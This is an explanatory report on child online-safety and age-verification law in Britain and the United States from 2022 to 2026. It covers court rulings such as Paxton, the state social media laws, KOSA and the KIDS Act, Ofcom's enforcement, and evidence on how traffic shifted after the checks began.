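Privacy and free-speech groups objected that these measures would affect everyone. They argued that adults would have to prove their age to read lawful material, and that companies facing large fines would remove posts that only came close to breaking the rules. A forum where people discuss recovering from an eating disorder might disappear along with one that encourages starvation. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* treats moderation duties and age checks as parts of the same burden on speech. These groups generally preferred parental controls and better enforcement against offenders.

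Bereaved parents had a strong reply about parental controls, because several had not known what their children were seeing. Some struggled for years to get the data from the companies. In response, the Act let Ofcom obtain information about a dead child's online activity for a coroner. But Molly Russell's case supports changes to what platforms recommend more directly than age checks. At 14 she was old enough to hold an Instagram account, and the platform could have stopped recommending self-harm material altogether, without checking anyone's age.

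On encryption, the charities said that a company should not be allowed to design a service on which it cannot see abuse. They pointed to software that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and reports only matches. Their opponents replied that encryption also protects children, including those hiding from a violent parent, and that a scanner on every phone would treat all users as suspects. Errors are a larger problem for software that looks for new abuse images, because it has to judge what a picture shows.

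Suppose a service carries a billion images a day, 5,000 of which show abuse. If scanning software finds 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, it reports 4,500 abusive images and about 10,000 innocent ones. Roughly seven in ten reports would be wrong, and somebody would have to look at private family photographs to find out which. Matching against known abuse images would produce far fewer errors but miss newly made material, which may show a child whom police could still rescue.

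Privacy groups also feared that governments would use scanners built for child abuse to look for other things. The charities could point out that the Act forbids this in private messages, but Parliament could allow scanning them for terrorism content by amending a few words in a section that already covers both subjects. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed requiring platforms to detect fraud automatically, alongside its measures on child-abuse images. Martin reports that Ofcom dropped the fraud proposal in November 2026 because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child-abuse images, and that it will consult on other harms in 2027.

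## State pornography laws and the US Supreme Court, 2022–2026

### Louisiana's law and its copies

In June 2022, while the British Parliament was still working on its online safety bill, Louisiana became the first American state to require pornography sites to check visitors' ages rather than rely on self-declaration. The sponsor, Laurie Schlegel, a Republican legislator and counsellor, said she acted after hearing the singer Billie Eilish describe watching violent pornography from about the age of 11. The law took effect on 1 January 2023.

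The law applies to companies that knowingly publish "material harmful to minors" on a website where more than a third of the content is such material. The threshold is meant to cover pornography sites but not general ones. A site with 400 explicit videos among 1,000 has to check ages, while a social network with a million explicit posts among 100 million does not. The law does not specify whether to count files, pages or hours of video.

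A site can accept a digital identity card or use a commercial system that relies on government-issued identification or "transactional data", such as mortgage or employment records. Louisiana already had a state-approved app, LA Wallet, that held residents' driving licences and could confirm that someone was over 18 without passing on a name. Not every state that copied the wording had such an app. Texas later conceded in court that it had no digital identity card, so its residents had to rely on government-issued identification or transactional data.

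Louisiana at first relied on private lawsuits for enforcement. A parent whose child got into a site that had failed to check ages could sue the company for damages and legal costs, and a visitor could sue a company that kept their identifying information after the check. This made such laws hard to challenge, because someone who wants a federal court to block a state law normally sues the official who enforces it, and no official enforced these. A federal judge dismissed the pornography industry's case against Utah's similar law for that reason in August 2023. Louisiana gave its attorney general power to seek fines in 2023. Texas relied on its attorney general from the start, which gave the industry an official to sue.

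Liu and Scheffler list effective dates for such laws in six states by the end of 2023, 15 by the end of 2024 and 25 by the end of 2025. Missouri's is a regulation rather than a statute. Of the 25 states, 16 accept government identity documents, 13 name digital identity cards, 18 name commercial systems that draw on transactional data or other databases, and three mention financial documents. Some states' laws cover more sites because Kansas lowered the one-third threshold to a quarter of a site's content, and South Dakota and Wyoming dropped the threshold. In April 2026, Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin vetoed a bill with the one-third threshold, calling it a violation of personal privacy.

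### What happened to searches and traffic

Pornhub, the best-known pornography site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from most other states with age-verification laws. Its owner, Aylo (formerly MindGeek), said that the site's traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80% after the checks began, and argued that people had moved to sites that ignored the law. The figure shows only a drop in visits from Louisiana internet addresses, not where those visitors went, and Aylo had an interest in showing that the laws failed.

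David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues tested the argument in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, a 2025 study of Google searches. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that had none, choosing the weights so that the two followed the same search trend before the law. They then measured how far the two diverged afterwards. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many assumptions, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result.

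Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, which the researchers treated as the main complying site, were 51% lower than the comparison predicted. Searches for XVideos, the largest site that did not comply, were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

These percentages have different baselines, so the first two do not cancel out. Suppose a state had 1,000 searches for Pornhub and 400 for XVideos before its law. Afterwards it would have 490 and about 592, a combined fall of 23%. If both sites had started with 1,000 searches, the total would hardly have changed. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, because regular users may type in the address. Because Pornhub withdrew from most of these states, the study measured the effect of losing the site as much as the effect of an age check.

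The larger limitation is that Google's data do not show who was searching. The laws could have kept many children out while adults moved to other sites, or children could have moved too. The study is good evidence that an age check at one site leads some of its visitors to use sites without checks, but weak evidence about how much pornography children see.

A rise in VPN use is ambiguous in the same way. The review site vpnMentor reported that VPN demand from Florida jumped 1,150% within hours of the state's law taking effect on 1 January 2025, the day Pornhub withdrew from the state. The spike was brief, and vpnMentor earns money from VPN sales, but the jump does suggest that many people immediately looked for a way round the rules.

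Some supporters considered the departure of pornography companies a success. In 2024, undercover reporters recorded Russell Vought, a conservative strategist who later became White House budget director, saying that he and his allies had wanted such withdrawals. Vought did not write the Louisiana law, and many legislators who voted for these laws may not have shared this aim. His remarks are evidence of a hidden purpose, but one of restricting pornography for adults rather than identifying them.

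### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

Texas's 2023 law kept Louisiana's one-third threshold and its list of accepted proofs of age. The state's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each day a site fails to comply, and up to $250,000 more if a minor gains access as a result. The law passed with one opposing vote. A trade association, several website operators and a performer sued, arguing that the law restricted adults' access to material they could lawfully see.

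The outcome depended on which of three tests applied. Each of the courts that heard the case chose a different one.

| Test | What the state must show | Who applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so | Trial court, 2023 | Law blocked |
| Rational-basis review | The law has some conceivable rational basis | Fifth Circuit appeals court, 2024 | Law upheld |
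| Intermediate scrutiny | The law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | Supreme Court, 2025 | Law upheld |

On 27 June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the rule from *Ginsberg* that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that the power to forbid something includes the ordinary means of enforcing the ban, and that requiring proof of age is one of them. Texans must show their age to buy alcohol, get a tattoo, marry or obtain a handgun licence. He concluded that adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid proving their age.

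That last step determined which test applied, because a law that directly regulates speech adults may lawfully see faces strict scrutiny. Thomas instead treated the burden on adults as incidental. He compared the law to a 1960s ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court had upheld even though it stopped protesters from burning theirs.

The majority also had a practical reason for avoiding strict scrutiny. Thomas could name only one speech restriction that the Court had subjected to strict scrutiny and upheld, a ban on aiding foreign terrorist organisations. He feared that applying the test would endanger age checks in shops, which nobody in the case wanted to abolish.

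Opponents of the Texas law relied on *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to federal internet laws. Thomas answered that those laws were bans that offered an age check only as a defence, whereas Texas has to prove that a site did not check ages. He also pointed to changes in technology since the 1990s. By 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, and in 2019 Pornhub published more than 150 years' worth of video.

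Texas had asked for the weakest test, rational-basis review, but the majority thought it too weak to catch a legislature that used a legitimate purpose "to disguise efforts to suppress fundamental rights". Texas conceded that it could not demand a sworn statement from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age. Intermediate scrutiny thus leaves courts some room to examine whether a law's stated purpose is a pretext.

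Once the majority had chosen the test, Texas won easily. The state did not have to show that age checks worked better than filters, or even as well, so evidence that users move to other sites could not have decided the case. The law left out search engines and most social networks, but this did not matter because a state may deal with part of a problem at a time. The majority also thought that websites and verifiers had "every incentive" to reassure their users about privacy.

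In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan agreed that protecting children from pornography is a compelling aim and that Texas might have no better way to do it. But she objected that the majority did not make Texas prove this. She argued that strict scrutiny should apply, as the Court had held in four earlier cases, because the law singles out speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it. She called the majority's reasoning circular because it found no direct burden on adults' rights by defining those rights to exclude freedom from age checks.

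Kagan also rejected the comparison with showing ID at a shop or club, because an online check leaves a record of someone's sexual tastes with a company that might sell it, lose it to hackers or have to produce it under a subpoena. Texas forbids sites and verifiers to keep identifying information, which addresses part of this concern if they comply. The trial court had put the cost of checks to websites at $40,000 or more per 100,000 visitors.

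The dissent is strongest on the questions the majority left undecided. The website operators said the Texas law did not allow face scans, which they considered less intrusive than identity documents. Texas said the law did allow them. The majority did not settle this, because it considered documents a legitimate choice either way. A state can therefore insist on a document even where a method that reveals less would work equally well. Texas's claim that its law permits face scans suggests that the state was not determined to collect names, but the ruling would have protected it even if it had been. The majority also did not decide whether a site may or must demand proof of age for its other content, or whether "obscene for minors" means obscene for a 17-year-old or for a toddler.

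### How far the ruling reaches

On a narrow reading, *Paxton* covers only material that is obscene for minors. Thomas's argument starts from children's lack of any right to see such material, but children do have a right to see most of what appears on social media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors, even though parents could still buy the games for them. The *Paxton* majority did not overrule that decision, and it accepted in a footnote that a law burdening fully protected speech faces the same test as a law banning it.

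The broader reading relies on the majority's claim that the power to set an age limit includes the power to check ages. That claim is not specific to pornography, and several of Thomas's examples, such as voting and marriage, involve fundamental rights. A state that could lawfully set an age limit for social media accounts could argue that it may also check users' ages. Liu and Scheffler expect states to start verifying other attributes in a similar way, and courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to those laws too. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, say that critics of *Paxton* had predicted the spread of age checks beyond pornography.

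The narrow reading fits the opinion's text better, because Thomas repeatedly tied the incidental burden to speech that children have no right to see. But it does not protect social media companies from age limits that rest on other grounds. States have tried two, arguing that a social media account is a contract with a child and that certain design features are addictive regardless of content.

### Age checks and parental consent for social media

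NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, has challenged most of the state laws on minors' use of social media. It usually won before *Paxton*, but its results since then have been mixed, with several important defeats in the appeals courts.

| State | Main requirements | Position after the latest major ruling or filing |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Age checks for new accounts; parental consent under 18 | Enforcement allowed during appeal, August 2025 |
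| California | Parental consent for personalised feeds under 18; age assurance from 2027 | Most of the law upheld at a preliminary stage, September 2025 |
| Tennessee | Age checks; parental consent under 18 | Appeal argued, February 2026 |
| Louisiana | Age checks; parental consent under 16 | Blocked; state's appeal pending, June 2026 |
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Upheld, June 2026; Supreme Court petition planned |
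| Nebraska | Age checks and parental consent under 18; monitoring tools for parents | Checks and consent blocked, June 2026; monitoring allowed, under appeal |
| Florida | No accounts under 14 and parental consent at 14 and 15, on some platforms | Block lifted, October 2026 |
| Georgia | Age checks; parental consent under 16 | Block lifted, October 2026 |

Mississippi named its law after Walker Montgomery, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after a blackmailer threatened to publish sexual images of him. In August 2025 the Supreme Court refused to stop the state from enforcing the law while an appeal continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In his view, NetChoice had not shown that it would suffer enough harm in the meantime to justify an emergency order.

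The small social network Bluesky then blocked users in Mississippi rather than collect their documents. It objected that it would have to check every user, not just those seeking adult material, and keep track of which ones were children, with fines of up to $10,000 per user for mistakes. Bluesky did introduce age checks in South Dakota and Wyoming, where the laws concerned only sexual material.

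Florida's law avoids some of these difficulties by focusing on design. It covers platforms with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and push notifications if at least a tenth of their daily users under 16 spend two hours a day there on average. It also requires platforms to close any account that they already treat, when choosing content or advertisements, as likely to belong to a child under 14. Platforms can meet this requirement by age inference alone.

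A federal judge blocked Florida's law in June 2025, but that November two of three Eleventh Circuit judges allowed it to take effect in *CCIA NetChoice v. Uthmeier* (2025). They thought it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny because it kept children from opening accounts on certain platforms rather than barring them from all social media. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, writing that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. She has a point about speaking, because people without accounts can read or watch on some platforms but can rarely post.

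The appeals court overturned the block itself in October 2026. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the law was as likely to affect Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, as Instagram, which supports the view that Florida was not targeting particular opinions. On 15 October the same court lifted the block on Georgia's law, finding that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports. Georgia's law applies to adults more directly than Florida's because a platform must make commercially reasonable efforts to verify account holders' ages or treat everyone as a minor.

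Ohio's 2023 statute relies on contract law, requiring platforms that children are likely to use to get a parent's verifiable consent before making a contract with anyone under 16. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) describes fines of up to $1,000 a day at first, rising to as much as $10,000 a day after 90 days. On 18 June 2026 the court reversed a ruling that had struck the law down. The two judges in the majority wrote separately, and the third dissented.

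Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, applied strict scrutiny and still upheld Ohio's law. He described parental consent as a small burden aimed precisely at the harm of children agreeing on their own to terms that let companies exploit them. He acknowledged that much of the evidence linking social media to poor mental health shows only correlation, although some experiments point to a causal effect. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that *Brown* requires a direct causal link. Clay considered *Brown* different because it concerned harm from a particular kind of content, whereas Ohio was addressing the effects of using social media in general.

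Clay also dismissed the alternative of teaching parents about existing controls, because parents may not know which platforms their children have joined. The Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view of parents in *Ashcroft*, where it refused to assume that they would fail to act. Clay's assumption is more realistic about how quickly teenagers change apps, but it would weaken the case for parental controls almost everywhere.

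The ruling may also make such laws harder to challenge. Clay and Judge Alice Batchelder held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of children, because its members profit from the habits that Ohio wants to limit. If other courts agree, children or their parents will have to bring those claims themselves, and few can afford to. In August, the full appeals court declined to rehear the case. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice previewed its petition to the Supreme Court in an October filing. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether a state may require age checks or parental consent for social media, although in July 2026 it let Texas enforce a parental-consent law for app stores.

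Parental consent can require more identification than an age check, because the platform has to find out which users are children and then establish that a particular adult is the parent of a particular child. A face scan can show that someone is an adult, but not whose parent they are. A strict check of parenthood would require names and family records, while a lenient one would let a child get consent from any willing adult.

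In June 2026, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and consent rule but left in force a requirement that platforms give parents tools to monitor their children's accounts. NetChoice has appealed against that requirement, which covers messages between minors and other users, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026). Louisiana has asked the Fifth Circuit to lift the block on its social media law, according to Law360's *Louisiana Asks 5th Circ. To Lift Block Of Social Media Law*. The Sixth Circuit heard NetChoice's case against Tennessee on the same day as the Ohio case.

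A 2024 California law bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. The trial judge refused to block the law's age-assurance rule, reasoning that a check running in the background does not restrict what adults can see. That reasoning favours inferring users' ages over checking their documents. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the law at a preliminary stage but found it too early to judge the age-assurance rule, which was not due to apply until 2027.

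## The Kids Online Safety Act and liability for not knowing a user's age, 2022–2026

While states were ordering websites to check users' ages, Congress was debating the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which could lead companies to check ages even though it does not require them to. Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) introduced the bill in February 2022, a few months after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

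The bill's duty of care would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features such as endless scrolling, to prevent specified harms to minors (people under 17). Minors' accounts would default to the most protective settings, such as limits on who can contact them. Parents would get tools to see a child's settings and restrict time and spending.

A platform could meet the duty of care by changing a feature for everyone, but the default settings and parental tools apply only to users whom the platform "knows" to be minors. Their reach therefore depends largely on what counts as knowing.

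### How the bill changed before 2026

Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argued that the original bill would in effect have made platforms verify the age "and thus the identity of every user" (quoted in Techdirt's *Congress Pretends It's Fixed All The Problems With KOSA; It Hasn't*). In December 2022 the sponsors limited the duty of care to cases where a platform should know that a user is a minor. American Action Forum objected in *The Kids Online Safety Act Lame Duck Push* (2022) that this standard still went beyond existing children's privacy law and left companies unsure how to comply.

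In 2023 the sponsors changed the test to "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" and added a clause stating that the bill did not require age verification. In February 2024 they removed the power of state attorneys general to enforce the duty of care, leaving that to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Gay and transgender rights groups had feared that conservative state officials would use the duty against material about gender and sexuality, and several then dropped their opposition.

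The Senate passed the bill, combined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who voted against it, accepted that the bill was meant to protect children but predicted a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences", according to the Congressional Record (2024). A House version would have limited the duty of care to social media and gaming companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users worldwide, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The House never voted on either version. Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced the Senate version in May 2025.

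### The House and Senate texts of 2026

In March 2026 a House committee voted along party lines to combine a weaker KOSA with 11 other bills in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then agreed on a compromise with more privacy protection and more room for state laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed the compromise on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The House used a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes.

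The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended KOSA on 5 August. The main differences, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), are these:

| | KOSA section of the House's KIDS Act | Senate's KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable policies to address listed harms | Reasonable care in designing features, to prevent listed harms |
| Harms | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol; financial deception | The same, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and some anxiety and depression |
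| Services | Mainly social media | Also online games, messaging and video streaming |
| Knowledge standard | "Know or should have known" | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by objective circumstances |
| FTC guidance on that standard | None | Required |
| Age verification | Not required | Not required |

### What counts as knowing

Suppose a 13-year-old girl has told a social network that she is 25. She posts about her eighth-grade homework, and her friends publicly congratulate her on turning 13.

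Under an actual-knowledge standard, a company is liable only if it knew a user's age, for instance because an employee had read a complaint from her mother. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from under-13s, applies this standard to sites that are not aimed at children. The standard gives companies a reason not to ask users their age, because a company that learns a user is a child acquires duties towards her.

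The "willful disregard" standard closes part of that gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), a court would probably want evidence that the company believed the user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Switching off software that had begun to flag the girl's account might qualify. The KIDS Act uses this standard, alongside actual knowledge, for its rules on market research and data brokers.

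Under the Senate's "fairly implied" wording, a regulator could use the homework and birthday posts as evidence even if nobody at the company had noticed them. The House's "should have known" standard depends on what a reasonably diligent company would have learned, which might include facts the actual company never gathered. Courts could treat the two standards alike. But the House bill, though weaker on the harms it covers, may put more pressure on companies to investigate.

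### When checking everyone costs less than not knowing

A hypothetical photo-sharing app has 10 million American users, 1 million of them under 17. It earns $20 a year from each adult. Losing a case over children it failed to protect would cost it $100 million in penalties, legal fees and redesign. It can trust the birth dates users enter, infer ages from data it already holds, or require everyone to scan their face or an identity document.

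At 40 cents per user, about the minimum the Texas trial court estimated for pornography sites, checking everyone's age costs $4 million. If 5% of the 9 million adults leave rather than comply, the app loses another $9 million. Inferring users' ages costs $3 million.

Now suppose a company that relies on users' stated birth dates has a 1% chance of losing a case each year under an actual-knowledge standard and a 20% chance under a "should have known" standard. Inference reduces the 20% to 8%, and checking everyone reduces it to 2%. Under actual knowledge, either method raises the risk from 1% to 2%, because the company then knows about more children it might fail to protect. The totals below add the expected legal loss to the cost of each method.

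| Method | Cost of method | Total under actual knowledge | Total under "should have known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust birth dates | $0 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Infer ages | $3 million | $5 million | $11 million |
| Check everyone | $13 million | $15 million | $15 million |

Under the looser standard, trusting users' stated birth dates goes from the cheapest choice to the most expensive. Inferring ages now costs the least, provided courts accept it as diligent. If inference reduced the risk only to 15%, its total cost would be $18 million, and checking every user would be cheaper.

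The app could also give every user the children's settings. If that cost $2 of advertising revenue per adult, or $18 million in total, checking everyone's age would still be cheaper. A service that lost only 50 cents per adult would lose $4.5 million and have little reason to learn anyone's age. Companies that earn the most from treating adults differently from children are therefore under the most pressure to check ages.

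The clause disclaiming age verification helps the app only if it makes the app less likely to lose a case. The clause would stop a regulator from arguing that the law required the app to check ages, but it might not stop the regulator from arguing that the app should have recognised a particular child. Roll Call reports that Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, expects services to rely on driving licences, passports, face scans and analysis of users' activity. The Congressional Research Service also thinks some operators might verify ages to be sure of complying, while others might change their services for everyone.

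A second disclaimer in the KIDS Act gives companies a better argument. Under it, nothing in the Act may be read to require a company to collect personal information about age that it does not already collect in the normal course of business. A court could conclude that a company "should have known" only what its existing data showed. That reading would favour inferring age from existing data over checking documents, but the first company to rely on it would risk a large penalty. Immunity for companies that use a particular anonymous method would remove much of the risk, but neither bill's age-verification disclaimer provides it. The Senate bill requires FTC guidance with examples and best practices, which might at least reduce the uncertainty.

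The KIDS Act would also make sorting users by age harder than checking whether they are 18. Its safety rules distinguish children under 13 from teenagers aged 13 to 16, while its privacy rules distinguish children under 14 from teenagers aged 14 to 17. A platform subject to both would have to recognise five groups: under 13, 13, 14 to 16, 17, and adults. Face estimation cannot reliably distinguish ages this close together, and many teenagers lack identity documents. A cautious company could extend the stricter rules to older teenagers, but it would still have to identify which users are teenagers. No version of KOSA has taken effect, so nobody has observed which of these choices platforms would make.

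### What the KIDS Act requires

The Act does require age checks for pornography. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) adopts Louisiana's one-third threshold. Within a year of enactment, sites above that threshold would have to use technology that determines whether a user is "more likely than not" to be under 18, and block those who are. A user's own statement of age would not be enough.

The site could choose its method, and the Act disclaims any requirement for government identification. The "more likely than not" test is lenient. A face scan that put the chance that a visitor was an adult at 60% would apparently satisfy it, whereas Ofcom would expect a site to add a safety margin. Sites and their verifiers could keep, share or use the data only as far as the check strictly required. These terms count against the idea that the sponsors wanted to collect names. However, the Act's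 general disclaimer about collecting age information has no exception for pornography sites, so it appears to conflict with their specific duty to check age. A court would probably give priority to that duty.

The KIDS Act would require social networks to turn on the most protective settings for users they know are minors, limit features that encourage compulsive use, and let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. Parents could restrict purchases and time spent, and would be notified when a stranger first tried to message their child. Only parents of under-13s could change privacy settings or disable messaging. An independent auditor would examine each platform every year. Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, the KIDS Act does not let a regulator order the scanning of encrypted messages, and it expressly imposes no requirement to decrypt them.

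The chatbot rules apply to users whom a provider knows, or should have known, to be under 17:

- The chatbot may not falsely claim to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist.
- The provider must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system when the user first interacts with it and whenever the user asks.
- If the user raises suicide, the provider must give details of a crisis hotline.
- After three hours of uninterrupted conversation, the chatbot must advise a break.
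- The provider must have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

A provider could give every user these disclosures and reminders at little cost, so this part of the Act gives providers much less incentive to check ages than the social media rules do. The GUARD Act, a separate bill, would require chatbot companies to check ages.

State laws would survive unless they conflicted with the federal one, and states could go further in protecting minors. The 25 state pornography laws could therefore largely remain, including those that list identity documents as an accepted way to verify age. The federal disclaimers would not stop states from requiring age checks on social media, although state laws that did so would still face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Pallone told the House that the Act was "a floor, not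 a ceiling", and that states could impose their own duty of care.

### The dispute over a duty of care

The sponsors argue that a company, unlike parents, controls its own design and sees its effects. A duty of care would also cover features that haven't been invented yet, which a list of required settings leaves out. Bereaved parents have campaigned for the Senate version at hearings and rallies. Yuqing Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, described young people from Washington state who had died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills through dealers on Snapchat. Both bills cover drug sales, so the difference between them matters more for self-harm and eating disorders. Gus Bilirakis, who sponsored KOSA in the House, told members that it addressed both, but the House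 bill's list of harms includes neither.

Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that social media companies would use the House bill to defend themselves against lawsuits over their products. The final text preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, which addresses much of her concern. A company could still tell a court that Congress had considered a federal duty of care and rejected it.

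Free-speech groups object that officials could use such a duty to influence what people read. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that the Senate bill would let the government treat protected speech as dangerous to minors. As critics of Britain's Online Safety Act had warned, a cautious platform might remove helpful posts along with harmful ones. To keep those posts available to adults, it would need to find out which users were adults. The duty of care could thus lead to age checks even though it does not depend on knowing a particular user's age.

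The sponsors reply that they are regulating design rather than content. Over several versions, they tied the duty to design features and protected minors' ability to search for material on their own. The current text covers anxiety and depression only where the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. These changes work well for endless scrolling or autoplay, which can keep a child awake whatever appears on the screen, but less well for recommendations, because whether a recommendation encourages an eating disorder depends on the content recommended.

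Giving the FTC enforcement of the duty of care in 2024 reassured groups that feared conservative state officials, but the president chooses the agency's leaders. When the committee approved the bill in August 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that the government could use the bill against gay and transgender young people. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), he accused the FTC under President Trump of already targeting transgender children.

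### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The KIDS Act is waiting in the Senate, where Blumenthal declared the revised House text "dead" a week before the House passed it, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). KOSA awaits a full Senate vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Blackburn counted 75 senators who support it, more than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, but the House would still have to accept the duty of care. The Senate's separate bill on age checks for pornography received a 15–13 vote in committee but stalled there because too few senators were present.

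Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on 9 October that lawmakers had not agreed on a compromise. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a minimum age for social media after the November elections. Platforms would then have to keep out children below that age, so they could no longer avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's settings. Bills that have not passed both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

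## What happened after Britain switched on age checks in July 2025

The Online Safety Act's child-protection duties for services with user posts took effect on 25 July 2025, six months after the duties on companies that publish their own pornography. Researchers can compare children's experiences before and after the change, because Ofcom had surveyed children a few months earlier and much of the industry began checking ages in the same few weeks. However, there is no comparison group, because the change affected the whole country at once. Platforms also had to change their moderation and recommendations from the same date, so age checks alone may not explain any change in what children saw.

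### Who started checking

Pornhub, XVideos and the other leading pornography sites introduced checks, as did Reddit, Discord, Bluesky, X and several dating apps. Ofcom ordered 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating apps to hand over their data. These 32 services completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The figure counts checks rather than people, and one person may have proved their age on several sites. The monthly total peaked in August and then declined, probably because many services store the result of a user's first check. The national total is higher because the sample leaves out most services and the count excludes age inference.

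The checks cost little, with a median price of about 6 pence, well below the Texas trial court's figure of 40 cents. Where Ofcom could estimate a service's average price, it was no more than 30 pence. Users seem to prefer methods that don't involve documents. When one pornography company offered five methods but no face scan, 55% of the checks relied on email records and 24% on the user's mobile operator.

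### Where the visitors went

In August 2025, 41 of the 100 most popular pornography services in Britain had age checks. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) put the number at 77 by the end of January. By June it had fallen to 64, which Ofcom attributes to sites without checks becoming more popular and pushing others out of the top 100. Another ten services blocked British visitors in June, which left 26 open to anyone.

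Compliance is much lower among small sites. About 90% of the busier services that Ofcom examined had age checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with less traffic. Small sites matter because the 100 most popular adult sites receive only a little over 20% of British visitors to adult sites.

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after July. Sites that introduced checks lost visitors sharply. Total visits to a group of 17 sites that never introduced them stayed broadly level, although ten of them grew, one from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Some people clearly moved to unchecked sites, as American users had done, but the overall decline suggests that many did not. Some may have hidden their location with a VPN, and the estimates miss anyone who turned one on before opening the site. Others may have watched less. In a survey by the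 Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had cut down since the checks began.

A site funded by advertising loses far more money when visitors leave than it spends on checks. A site that complies therefore loses money to competitors that don't, unless the regulator catches them. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had either added checks or blocked British users. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) lists fines totalling about £4.4 million for seven companies that run 24 sites. The largest is now £1.35 million, for 8579 LLC. AVS's £1 million fine was the largest when Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* discussed it.

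Investigations have changed the behaviour of most sites they reached, but Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services. Search engines make the rest easy to find. When Ofcom's staff searched for pornography without logging in, 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. The Act requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography, but not to check users' ages for it. Both companies have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

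### Whether children saw less pornography

The most direct evidence comes from tracking software, which does not depend on children's memory or honesty. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) recorded the browsing of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Fifty-four of the children (8%) opened a pornography site. Of those, 26 opened at least one site without age checks and so most likely saw pornography. The rest opened only sites with age checks.

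The median visit lasted five seconds, and 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests many children met an age check and left. However, the software stopped recording when a child turned on a VPN on an iPhone, so the study may have missed some of the children best at getting round the checks.

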